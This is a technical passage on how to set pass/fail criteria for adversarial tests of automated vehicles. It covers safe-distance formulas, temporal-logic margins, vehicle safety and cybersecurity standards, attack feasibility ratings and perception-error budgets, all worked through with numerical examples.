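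In the benign run, the distance part has a margin of 12 − 1 = 11. The speed part takes the best value in the first three seconds, which is 2 − 0 = 2. The margin of the whole rule is the smaller of the two, 2, so the car passes. In the attacked run, the distance part still has a positive margin, 2 − 1 = 1. But the car's lowest speed in the first three seconds is 5 metres per second, so the speed part has a margin of 2 − 5 = −3. The whole rule then has a margin of −3, and the car fails because it slowed down too late, although it never came within a metre of the pedestrian.

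The margin here mixes units because the calculation compares metres with metres per second. If the tester recorded speed in kilometres per hour, the same missed deadline would give −10.8. The sign would stay the same, but the size is meaningful only if the tester first puts both parts on a common scale. A real log also needs many samples a second to capture the closest approach, because a car moving at 10 metres per second covers 10 metres between samples in the table.

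A third operator, "until", can express the stop-sign rule. *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (2022), which uses the logic to monitor traffic rules, defines it as requiring one statement to hold until another becomes true within a time interval. A tester can use it to require that the bumper stay behind the line until the car's speed drops to zero, and can set a deadline for the stop.

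### The safe distance behind another car

A fixed limit of one metre makes sense for a pedestrian standing still, but the safe distance behind a moving car depends on both cars' speeds. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at Mobileye, a developer of driver-assistance and automated driving systems, derived a formula for this distance in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model, responsibility-sensitive safety, expresses a driver's duty of care in mathematical rules, the first of which is not to hit anyone from behind.

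The formula assumes a bad case. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at a rate b_max. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react and may even accelerate during that time, at up to a rate a. It then brakes at b_min or harder. If v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, the smallest safe distance is:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

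The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

The formula compares only where the two cars stop, which is enough because it assumes the front car brakes harder than the rear one. Once the rear car is faster, it stays faster until it stops, and the gap keeps shrinking. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when the rear car stops. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked proof that the model prevents collisions along the direction of travel. The researchers also derived monitors from the model to check cars in simulation.

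Hasuo gives example values of 0.3 seconds for the response time, 2 metres per second squared for the acceleration, and 4 and 8 metres per second squared for the two braking rates. If both cars travel at 50 km/h, the safe distance is 4.2 + 0.1 + 26.2 − 12.1 = 18.4 metres. With a response time of one second, it rises to about 34 metres.

Hasuo also describes a safety score based on the formula, the actual distance minus d_min, which is negative when the car is too close. A car can be too close without violating the model, because the front car may have caused this by braking. The rear car must then make the "proper response", which is to brake at b_min or harder within the response time. A pass/fail rule based on the model therefore fails a car that is too close and does not make this response. If a removal attack hides the vehicle in front and the attacked car drives on, the car can fail this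 rule well before it hits anything.

The guarantee depends on the assumptions, so it fails if the front car reverses, if that car hits a wall and stops faster than any brakes could stop it, or if the road is too icy for the rear car to reach b_min. A tester could cover more cases by assuming a higher b_max, but at the extreme the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary. At 50 km/h, that would raise the safe distance from 18.4 metres to 30.5. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that this would not allow traffic to flow normally, and they want regulators to set the values.

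The formula implicitly assumes that the car knows where the other vehicle is, and an adversarial test also tries to make that assumption false. Hasuo notes that perception errors can corrupt the values the rule depends on. If a car uses the formula internally and an attack hides the vehicle ahead, the car's own check will pass, so the tester has to apply the formula to the true positions.

### Which harms the rules must cover

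Shen and colleagues divide the harms that attackers aim to cause into safety hazards, traffic-rule violations and mobility degradation (a car left stuck on the road). A single pass/fail rule cannot cover all three.

| Harm | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Collision | r = closest distance to a person − 1 m |
| Traffic-rule violation | r = distance to the stop line, up to the first standstill |
| Needless braking | r = braking needed + 2 m/s² − hardest braking |
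| Standing still | r = 20 s − delay compared with the benign run |

The limits are only illustrations. The car fails the run if any of the values is negative.

A rule that counts only collisions is not enough. For example, an attack could make a car travelling at 50 km/h on an empty test track detect a phantom object, brake at 6 metres per second squared and stop after 16 metres. The car would pass under this rule because nothing was in front of it or behind it.

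On a public road, another car might have been following 15 metres behind at the same speed. If its driver reacts after one second and brakes equally hard, it stops about a metre behind the first car. If the driver takes a second and a half to react, the two collide. The track test has the same result in both cases because it included no second car. The safe-distance rule would not distinguish them either, because it makes the following driver responsible for keeping far enough back.

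The needless-braking rule catches this behaviour. For a run with one braking event, the tester calculates the braking that the true objects required. For a stationary object, this is the speed squared divided by twice the distance. The required braking on the empty track is zero, so r is 0 + 2 − 6 = −4 and the car fails. If a real pedestrian had been standing 25 metres ahead, the car would have needed to brake at 3.9 metres per second squared. Braking at 5 would give r = 0.9, and the car would pass.

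Li and colleagues point out that some test methods assess only safety, and that a system can often pass them by not driving forward. A limit on delay prevents this, provided the tester also decides when to end a run in which the car never moves again.

Li and colleagues found that most test methods either ignore traffic rules or check only simple ones, such as stopping at red lights. Rules about giving way at junctions are harder to check because the tester needs to know which lanes have priority and what each vehicle was doing, and the interfaces of common simulators often do not supply this information.

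### Binary verdicts and graded margins

A binary verdict suits behaviour that is unacceptable in any amount. Sadeghi and colleagues used binary outcomes for this reason and proposed judging the whole system by its failure rate over a set number of scenarios. A binary rule also prevents a manufacturer from offsetting a collision with good results elsewhere.

A weighted score can let a driving system make up for collisions by doing well on other measures. *SafeBench*, by Xu, Ding and colleagues, combines ten measures into one overall score for each system, including collisions, ignored red lights, route completion and average acceleration. Suppose a simpler score gives 60% of the weight to avoiding collisions and 40% to completing routes. A car that never collides but completes only 40% of its routes scores 0.60 + 0.16 = 0.76. A car that collides in a fifth of its runs but completes every route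 scores 0.48 + 0.40 = 0.88, so it ranks higher despite its collisions. *SafeBench* also reports the ten measures separately, so readers can see how each system did on each one.

The reason to use a margin is that it carries more information than a pass/fail verdict. A car that stays 1.02 metres from the pedestrian and one that stays four metres away both pass, but the first may fail after a slight change in the attack. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) makes the same point in general terms.

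Margins are especially useful for finding failures because they can show where to test next. If moving a printed pattern to the left at a junction lowers the margin r from 3.0 to 1.2, the tester can try moving it further left. Pass/fail results would not show this change if the car passed both times. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020) applies this approach to responsibility-sensitive safety rules written in signal temporal logic.

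However, the margin r does not measure how likely or how serious a failure is. A car that comes 30 centimetres too close gets the same r at walking pace as at 50 km/h. The safest approach is therefore to base the verdict on the sign of r, report the size of r alongside it, and never let a good margin on one rule offset a failure on another.

### Safe stops, near misses and unavoidable collisions

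Suppose a car detects that a laser is interfering with its LiDAR, slows down gently and parks at the side of the road. It has not endangered anyone, so it should pass the collision rule. But an attacker who wanted to strand the car has succeeded, so the tester should record the stop under the mobility rule. A manufacturer may reasonably ask for a looser mobility limit for such stops, provided it asks before the test.

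The looser limit should apply only if the log records that the car detected the attack, because a car that stops for a phantom can look the same from outside as one that stops because it detected an attack. The stop must also meet the other rules, so a car that stops on a level crossing would still fail. Benign runs then test whether the car also stops without an attack.

A near miss is a pass if r is positive. If a car clears the dummy by 1.05 metres and the tester feels that this was too close, the limit was too low. The tester should raise it and score all the runs again, not fail only that one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a reason not to count near misses as accidents. They doubt that the number of disengagements, in which a human safety driver takes over to prevent an accident, is a reliable guide to accidents in rare, difficult situations. A tester who wants to limit near misses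 can add a separate rule for them, for example on time to collision.

Some collisions are beyond any driver's control. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show a car surrounded by others on a multi-lane road, which cannot avoid a crash if they steer into it. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) argues that the duty not to hit anyone should lapse once a collision becomes unavoidable, since nobody can design a controller to meet an impossible duty.

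Crashes caused by other vehicles are common in simulated tests. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 192 crashes produced by the test generator AV-Fuzzer, which attributed 151 of them to the other vehicles. Other vehicles were also responsible for all 1,109 crashes produced by another method, which placed vehicles at random and moved them at constant speed. A tester who counts these crashes as failures learns little about the car being tested.

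But an attack can make a collision unavoidable. In the earlier example, a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. If an attack hides him for two seconds, only 12 metres remain, and the car would have to brake at about 8 metres per second squared, instead of the 2.4 that would have been enough when he first stepped out. A car that can manage only 6 can no longer avoid him. The tester should therefore ask whether a car with correct perception could have avoided the collision from the moment the hazard appeared. In this case it could, so the tested car fails.

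Asking whether the car could have avoided the collision can excuse too much if the tester considers only what the car did after the hazard appeared. A car travelling at 50 km/h has no chance of stopping in time for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead. But responsibility-sensitive safety also requires caution where visibility is limited, and a careful driver might have passed the van more slowly.

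### Failures that the attack did not cause

To attribute a failure to the attack, the tester compares the attacked run with the benign run.

| Benign run | Attacked run | What the tester records |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | No failure |
| Pass | Fail | A failure caused by the attack, if it recurs |
| Fail | Fail | A failure of the car, but not a success for the attack |
| Fail | Pass | A failure of the car, and no evidence that the attack makes it safer |

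If the car fails both with and without the attack, counting the failure as a success for the attack would inflate the system-level attack success rate.

Comparing one benign run with one attacked run can mislead, since the same car may behave differently when the tester repeats the test. Li and colleagues warn that reproducible behaviour is far from guaranteed in current automated driving systems. The tester therefore has to compare failure rates over repeated runs. If a car fails two of ten benign runs and seven of ten attacked runs, the attack appears to raise the failure rate by 50 percentage points, though with so few runs chance could still explain the difference.

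A pass in both runs is also weak evidence if the test was too easy. Li and colleagues describe a car that joins a main road while another vehicle approaches the same merging point. If both drive at the same constant speed and a collision is possible only within five metres of that point, they can collide only if their distances to it differ by 10 metres or less. With a difference of 12 metres, a car that ignores the other vehicle will still pass. Li and colleagues therefore recommend tests that the car would fail if it kept its speed. In an adversarial test, the tester can check whether the scenario is hard enough by deleting the other vehicle from the planner's input for a whole run. If the car still passes, the scenario cannot show whether an attack that hides the vehicle is dangerous.

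## What pass marks do vehicle standards and regulators set?

Most vehicle standards let the manufacturer set the pass mark. The few fixed limits apply mainly to what the vehicle does, such as not touching a pedestrian dummy, and none is tested by attacking the sensors during a drive. Cybersecurity rules cover attacks but set no limits on how the vehicle drives. The table lists the main standards and regulations as of October 2026.

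| Instrument | Numerical limit? | What it applies to | Deliberate attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448, hazards without a fault | The manufacturer chooses it | Vehicle behaviour | Outside its scope |
| ISO/PAS 8800, AI in road vehicles | The manufacturer chooses it | The AI component | No attack test |
| UL 4600, safety cases | The manufacturer chooses it | The whole vehicle, with evidence on perception | Requires a security plan |
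| ISO/SAE 21434, cybersecurity engineering | None for driving | Electronic systems | Yes |
| UN Regulation 155, cybersecurity approval | None for driving | The manufacturer's processes and the vehicle type | Yes |
| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | Yes | The vehicle and the range of its sensors | Through Regulation 155 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, fully automated vehicles | Yes | The vehicle | Through Regulation 155 |
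| UN Regulation 185 and a parallel global regulation, automated driving | Few | The vehicle and the manufacturer's processes | Through separate cybersecurity rules |
| US standard FMVSS 127, automatic emergency braking | Yes | The vehicle | No |

### Standards that leave the number to the manufacturer

ISO 21448 applies when nothing in the car is broken but its sensors or algorithms reach their limits. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as a low sun that hides a pedestrian from the camera, and must show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They use an acceptance criterion, which expresses the tolerable risk, and a validation target, which is the amount of testing needed to show that the car meets it. For illustration, a criterion might allow one episode of needless hard braking in 10,000 hours of driving. The standard prescribes no figure, but a manufacturer can derive its own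 from accident statistics or from how well people drive.

Hoss and colleagues reviewed the standard's 2019 predecessor, which dealt with driver assistance, and found that it listed aspects of perception to test but did not specify the tests. The 2022 edition extends to fully automated driving. It covers foreseeable misuse but not cybersecurity threats.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies similar reasoning to the AI component. Engineers start from the safety of the vehicle and derive requirements for the neural network, its training data and its tests. For a pedestrian detector, one requirement might limit how long it may lose track of a pedestrian less than 40 metres away. Here too, the manufacturer must work out the limit.

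UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that supports each safety claim with evidence. Hoss and colleagues note that a manufacturer who claims acceptable perception performance must report at least the false negative and false positive rates. The standard therefore requires component-level results but sets no maximum for either rate. If a detector misses 2% of pedestrians, the manufacturer has to explain why the vehicle is still safe.

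An older standard, ISO 26262, does contain fixed figures. For the most critical functions, the target is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. That target covers failures such as a faulty memory chip, but a network can mistake a pedestrian for a shadow while running on perfect hardware. The deeper problem, according to Hoss and colleagues, is that ISO 26262 relies on engineers to specify everything a function should do. Engineers can't do this for pedestrian detection, because nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like.

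### Limits on what the vehicle does

*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a rule from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, sets the simplest pass mark. It created FMVSS 127, which requires new light vehicles to detect an imminent crash with a vehicle or pedestrian ahead and brake automatically. The car must avoid all contact in the tests, as AftermarketNews' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking* reports.

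In the tests with a vehicle ahead, the car drives at up to 80 km/h if the driver does nothing, and at up to 100 km/h if the driver brakes too weakly. The pedestrian tests go up to 65 km/h and include darkness. Two further tests check for needless braking at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover roadworks, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. In both tests, the system must add less than 0.25 g of braking (about 2.5 metres per second squared).

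The standard therefore has limits for both missed and phantom objects, and neither depends on how the car perceives its surroundings. A tester could repeat the same manoeuvres under attack, using the official test as the benign run. The result would have no legal force, but the tester could use the standard's limits instead of inventing new ones.

Manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply with FMVSS 127. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes how litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration have made the standard's timing and final form uncertain.

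The European Union has limits for fully automated vehicles. The European Commission's 2022 regulation, which has since been amended and has a consolidated version dated 24 March 2026, originally set the following requirements for emergencies:

- If the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can, the automated car must not hit it, provided that no other vehicle has cut in.
- At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must not hit a pedestrian who crosses in full view at no more than 5 km/h, or a cyclist who crosses at no more than 15 km/h.
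- If something hides the pedestrian or cyclist until late, the car must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

The last requirement accepts that some collisions are unavoidable. For a vehicle that cuts in, the regulation draws the line at a minimum time to collision:

minimum time to collision = v / (2β) + ρ + τ / 2

Here v is the closing speed, β the braking rate, ρ the time the car takes to start braking and τ the time the brakes take to reach full strength. The regulation normally assumes that β is 6 metres per second squared, ρ is 0.1 seconds and τ is 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, the limit is 1.16 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.41 seconds, or a gap of just under 20 metres. If the other vehicle cuts in with more room than this, the automated car must avoid a collision. For a vehicle with standing passengers, which cannot brake as hard, the limit rises to 3.05 seconds.

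The cut-in rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. That condition is ambiguous in an adversarial test, because a removal attack can delete a vehicle in plain view from the LiDAR data. A tester should count such a vehicle as visible, since otherwise the attack would exempt the car under test from the rule.

The regulation also gives an indicative figure for overall risk. Manufacturers must define their own acceptance criteria, but a footnote suggests one death per ten million hours of operation for bringing a vehicle to market. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each running ten hours a day, would accumulate that many hours in about two years and nine months. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. An adversarial test alone cannot show whether a vehicle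 meets such a limit, because that also depends on how often attacks will happen.

UN Regulation 157 is unusual in setting requirements for the sensors as well as the vehicle. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver is free to do something else. The original version required the sensors to have a forward detection range of at least 46 metres. Hoss and colleagues describe tests that place small targets, such as pedestrians and motorcycles, near the edge of the required field of view. An independent test organisation chooses the positions and speeds, so a manufacturer cannot tune the system to a few known cases. The 46-metre requirement applies to range, not accuracy, so a sensor that meets it can still miss a nearby pedestrian.

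### The careful human driver

The UN forum adopted the global rules in June 2026 as two texts. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, while a parallel Global Technical Regulation is open to countries with other systems, including the United States. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July. It becomes binding unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months, so it cannot take effect before late January 2027. The Global Technical Regulation has no direct effect, because each country first has to decide which parts to take into its own law, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains.

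Neither text relies mainly on test limits. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and on-road monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. Sidley likewise says the global text avoids a single performance metric.

The new rules instead require the system to be free of unreasonable risk and to drive at least as safely as "a competent and careful human driver". Under a British proposal of May 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply this level of safety. The proposal allows comparing the car with a model of a driver or judging its behaviour. The guidance was still in draft before a UN session in September.

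The guidance in UN Regulation 157 models a careful driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g (7.6 metres per second squared). At 50 km/h, this driver covers 16 metres before the brakes begin to act and stops after about 33 metres. The modelled driver would therefore stop in time if a pedestrian stepped out 40 metres ahead, but not if the pedestrian stepped out 25 metres ahead. An automated car that hits the pedestrian in the 40-metre case has done worse than the benchmark.

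In the second case, a judgement based on behaviour could still fail a car that had been going too fast before the danger appeared. A comparison with the driver model would not fail the car for its earlier speed, because the model starts only when the danger appears.

The human benchmark is demanding for many attacks because they would not affect a person. A laser pulse that adds a false point to LiDAR data is invisible to a human driver, and a pattern that hides a stop sign from a neural network may look like graffiti. The modelled driver therefore reacts as if there were no attack. The benchmark is less demanding when the attack would also deceive a person. If somebody puts a realistic dummy in the road, a careful driver brakes hard, so an automated car that does the same meets the benchmark.

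### What manufacturers and regulators say against fixed limits

One objection is that nobody yet knows the right numbers. The US regulator wrote in a January 2025 proposal that the data, methods and metrics for automated driving performance standards did not yet exist. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US carmakers' trade association, quotes this statement in its comments on the draft global regulation. The association fears that setting a human benchmark before anyone can measure it would create more ambiguity.

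The alliance also objects to absolute rules, such as the draft's requirement that the car's driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions". It calls this requirement unachievable because sensors can be obscured, road users are unpredictable and cars cannot stop instantly. It prefers a rule against unreasonable risk, which would allow for collisions that happen even though the system works properly.

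The point about stopping distances is sound, and the EU regulation already allows for it with its rule on hidden pedestrians. The point about obscured sensors is harder to accept in an adversarial test, because an attacker may obscure the sensor on purpose. A general exception for obscured sensors would excuse the failures the test is meant to find.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation asks for objective performance metrics and acceptance criteria for particular scenarios, partly because US law requires federal vehicle standards to be objective and measurable. It complains that the draft demands tests of all "reasonably foreseeable" situations without specifying how many are enough. However, it has also asked a court to review FMVSS 127, which has measurable limits of this kind.

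Letting manufacturers write their own acceptance criteria also has a weakness, because they may choose ones that their cars already meet. The alliance itself points out that regulating a company's processes does not guarantee a minimum level of safety and depends on the judgement of the people involved. The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* welcomes the UN rules but treats them as a beginning, not as definitive validation of the technology.

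### How security engineers rate an attack

Safety engineering assumes that nobody is trying to make the car fail. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in situations where it could occur, and how well the people involved could prevent it. This works for hazards like a brake fault on a wet motorway, because engineers can estimate how much driving happens on wet motorways.

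Security engineers usually have no such frequency, so they estimate how difficult the attack would be. ISO/SAE 21434 calls this the attack feasibility rating. One method in the standard adds up points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, opportunity, and equipment an attacker needs. More points mean a more difficult attack. In the standard's example scale, a total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

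The table applies this scale to two imaginary attacks. The ratings are illustrative.

| Factor | Printed pattern on a stop sign | Laser aimed at a moving car's LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 |
| Opportunity | Easy: 1 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
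| Total | 11, high feasibility | 21, low feasibility |

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the attacker needs confidential details of the car's detector, the printed pattern gets 7 more points and its feasibility drops to medium. If somebody publishes the software and a building guide for the laser, a proficient amateur might need only a week. The laser attack's total would then fall from 21 to 15, and its feasibility would rise to medium.

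Engineers combine this feasibility rating with the harm the attack could do, then decide whether to reduce, avoid, share or accept the risk. The standard does not define which risks are acceptable. An attack can also be highly feasible without changing how the vehicle drives. The stop-sign patterns in Wang and colleagues' first experiment were cheap to print, but the simulated car still stopped every time.

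UN Regulation 155 requires this kind of analysis for approval. The manufacturer must have an audited system for managing cybersecurity, assess the risks to each vehicle type, and carry out "appropriate and sufficient" testing of its protections. It must also monitor for new attacks once the vehicles are on the road. The regulation sets no minimum number of attacks to test and no maximum attack success rate.

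### Where a spoofed sensor falls, and how to argue about it

If the setting sun dazzles a car's camera and the car fails to see a pedestrian, the case falls under ISO 21448. The standard excludes security threats, so it does not cover the same failure when somebody causes it by pointing a lamp at the camera, even though the camera image and the collision may be the same.

The security rules do not fit the second case well either, because they mainly cover break-ins to a vehicle's electronics. The EU regulation requires protection from "unauthorised access" in accordance with UN Regulation 155. A person with a lamp or a sticker changes what the sensor measures without accessing the vehicle's systems, so the car processes a genuine measurement with its passwords and encryption intact.

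UN Regulation 155's list of threats includes some attacks on sensors, such as false satellite-positioning signals and a magnet used to deceive a gearbox sensor. A manufacturer can reasonably add a laser aimed at a LiDAR. However, the usual protections for electronic messages, such as checking who sent them, do not work on light reflected from a pedestrian. UN Regulation 157 requires that cyberattacks not impair the lane-keeping system, but the manufacturer demonstrates this by complying with Regulation 155, not by driving the car under attack.

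A manufacturer can close the gap with a joint safety and security argument in its safety case. The safety engineers start with a safety objective, such as that the car must not hit a pedestrian, and identify a perception error that could break it, such as losing the pedestrian for two seconds. The security engineers then list the ways an attacker could cause that error and rate how feasible each one is. These should include stickers and lasers as well as altered data inside the car. For every attack that is feasible enough to matter, the test team drives the car under attack and applies the pass/fail rule.

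If the car fails, the engineers can add a second type of sensor, make the car slow down when its sensors give conflicting readings, or restrict where it operates, and then test again. If they add radar and the car now stops for the pedestrian despite the laser, they can claim in the safety case that the car keeps its distance from pedestrians even when an attacker with this equipment and expertise is present. They have to specify the attacker's abilities because the test did not cover an attacker who can also interfere with the radar.

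The two kinds of rating cannot simply be multiplied. A "low" feasibility rating describes how difficult an attack is, but not whether it will happen once a year or never, so it cannot be added to a limit of one death in ten million hours. The manufacturer should therefore claim separately that ordinary driving meets the limit on overall risk and that the car still meets its safety objectives during a specified attack.

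The second claim can also become outdated without any change to the car. Suppose the manufacturer left the laser attack out of testing because it was too difficult to carry out when the safety case was written. If someone later publishes a guide to building the equipment, many more people may be able to carry out the attack. The security engineers then have to raise its feasibility rating, and the test team has to drive the car under that attack.

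## How much perception error can a safety objective tolerate?

Most standards leave the manufacturer to decide how often and for how long a detector may miss an object. The manufacturer can calculate that limit by working backwards from the safety objective. It starts with the point where the car must have stopped, finds the last point where the car can begin to brake, and then identifies the camera frames in which the detector has to find the object.

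### From the stop line back to the camera

A car drives at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) towards a stop sign at the stop line. The safety objective is to stop before crossing the line. The numbers are illustrative, but the same steps apply to any objective that depends on reacting in time.

If the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 13.4² / (2 × 6) = 15 metres to stop. Braking does not begin at once, because the car has to wait for the next frame, compute a plan and build up brake pressure. If this takes half a second after the tracker has confirmed the sign, the car travels another 6.7 metres. The engineers add 2 metres as a margin for errors in the measured distance. The tracker must therefore confirm the sign by:

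15 + 6.7 + 2 = 23.7 metres

If the camera can make out the sign from 45 metres away, the car has 21.3 metres, or 1.6 seconds, to confirm it. At ten frames a second, that is about 15 frames.

The tracker determines how many of the 15 frames the detector can miss. Suppose an attack gives the detector a 70% chance of missing each frame, independently of the others. A tracker that accepts the sign after one detection and then keeps the track fails only if the detector misses all 15 frames, which has a probability of 0.7^15, or about 0.5%.

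A tracker that needs three detections in a row does much worse. Let a(n) be the chance that no three consecutive detections have occurred in the first n frames. For n of 4 or more:

a(n) = a(n − 1) − 0.7 × 0.3³ × a(n − 4)

The last term is the chance that the first run of three detections ends exactly at frame n, which requires three detections, a miss just before them, and no earlier run. Starting from a(0) = a(1) = a(2) = 1 and a(3) = 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973, this gives a(15) = 0.76, so the tracker fails to confirm the sign in time in about 76% of approaches.

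| Frames missed | Failure, one detection needed | Failure, three in a row needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | almost never | 0.7% |
| 50% | 0.003% | 32% |
| 70% | 0.5% | 76% |
| 90% | 21% | 99% |

The first tracker looks better only because the table leaves out phantom detections. If the detector reports a stop sign that isn't there in one frame out of a thousand, a tracker that accepts single detections gets a phantom every 100 seconds. If errors are independent, a tracker that requires three detections in a row would get one about once in three years of driving. A limit on needless braking therefore gives engineers a reason to choose the stricter tracker, which tolerates fewer misses.

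If the sign goes undetected in all 15 of those consecutive frames, both trackers fail every time. At constant speed, the car would record about 33 frames between 45 metres and the line, so an attack that hides the sign in only these 15 has a component-level success rate of 45%. That is well below the 70% in the earlier case, where the attack almost never defeated the first tracker.

A requirement on the detector should therefore specify a distance, a duration and a number of consecutive misses instead of an average. For a car whose tracker needs three detections in a row and drops an object after six misses, it could read:

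- Before the car comes within 23.7 metres of the line, the detector must report the sign in three consecutive frames.
- From then until the car stands still, the detector must never miss the sign six times in a row.

The tolerable miss rate also depends on how hard the car brakes. With gentler braking at 3.4 metres per second squared, the tracker has to confirm the sign while the car is still at least 35.1 metres away, which leaves only seven frames. At a miss rate of 70%, the first tracker fails in 8% of approaches and the second in 90%, although the detector is no worse than before.

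### A stop-sign test with a distance limit

Researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, used a similar criterion in simulation. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, calculated the stopping distance from the speed s in km/h, the reaction time r in seconds and the friction f between tyres and road:

stopping distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

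At 30 mph, with a reaction time of one second and dry asphalt (friction coefficient f = 0.75), a car needs just under 26 metres to stop. The researchers used 25.55 metres. They ran five detectors on the same images and averaged their confidence that a stop sign was present. The average had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign and not fall below that level afterwards, because a later drop could make the car release its brakes.

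In clear weather, with nothing in front of the sign, the detectors met the criterion easily. When a parked ambulance partly hid the sign, the average confidence was close to zero at 25.55 metres and stayed below 0.75 until the car was 13.55 metres away. With a one-second reaction time, the car would almost be at the sign when it began to brake.

The tests also included a scene-level attack, which altered the sign's contrast, texture and colour. Average confidence was about 0.65 between 44 and 35 metres, fell to 0.15 at 32 metres and recovered only to 0.40 by 25.55 metres, so the detectors failed.

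A real car might still have stopped at the altered sign. For the average to be 0.65, at least four of the five detectors must have reported the sign, and the car spent about two thirds of a second in that stretch. A tracker with a lower confidence limit could have confirmed the sign there and kept tracking it across the gap. The criterion includes no tracker, and the simulated car drove at constant speed whatever the detectors reported, so this is a component-level result with a limit taken from the driving task. Vassilev and colleagues say they chose the 0.75 for this scenario, not as a general safety limit.

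On wet asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.25, the stopping distance given by the formula rises to 51 metres. If the sign is visible only from 45 metres, even a perfect detector finds it too late for the car to stop, so the car has to drive more slowly.

### Comparing the planner's decisions

A distance limit works for one object in one manoeuvre. For whole recordings with many objects, researchers have looked for scores that give more weight to dangerous errors, so engineers can compare detectors without a driving test.

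One approach runs the planner twice, first on the true objects and then on the detected ones. In a metric by Philion and colleagues, which Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *USC*, describe, the planner gives each possible future position of the car a probability. The metric compares the two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

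D = sum over positions x of p(x) × ln( p(x) / q(x) )

Here p(x) is the probability based on the true objects, and q(x) is the probability based on the detected ones. If the detector misses a parked car that doesn't affect the plan, p and q are equal and D is zero.

A simplified planner might have only two options, stopping and driving on. With a pedestrian in the road, it stops with probability 0.9 when given the true objects. If the detector misses the pedestrian, that probability falls to 0.1, so D = 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9) = 1.76. If the detector instead reports a phantom on an empty road, the probability of stopping rises from 0.1 to 0.9, and D is again 1.76. The metric measures how much the decision changed but doesn't distinguish a missed pedestrian from needless braking, which have separate pass/fail rules.

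It also treats the plan based on the true objects as correct, so a perception error that leaves the plan unchanged is not penalized, even if that plan is to drive too fast. Schreier and colleagues tested a simpler measure of this kind, the average change in the planned path, and found that it predicted collisions less well than the nuScenes detection score (NDS).

### Giving more weight to critical objects

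Other metrics do without a planner and calculate from the true positions and speeds which objects matter. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, draw a critical zone around the car with the safe distances from responsibility-sensitive safety. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Predict the positions of the car and every true object over 1.1 times the time the car needs to brake to a standstill.
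2. Mark an object as safety-critical if it comes within the safe distance during that time and the detector has missed it.
3. Estimate the speed of the possible impact and multiply the score for that frame by a factor between 0.9 (almost no effect) and 0 (probably fatal).

At 30 mph and 6 metres per second squared, braking takes 2.2 seconds, so the prediction covers about 2.5 seconds. The metric also accounts for the time the detector needs to find an object and requires more accurate boxes at close range. But the zone applies only to real objects. Phantoms are included only in a general count of errors, where a phantom in the lane counts the same as one on the verge.

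Some of the same researchers later found fault with this metric. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, argue that its parts overlap and that the safe distances do not pick out the relevant objects well in critical situations. Their replacement gives each vehicle a criticality between 0 and 1, based on the time to collision (TTC) in seconds:

criticality = 1 / (1 + e^(3 × (TTC − 2.5)))

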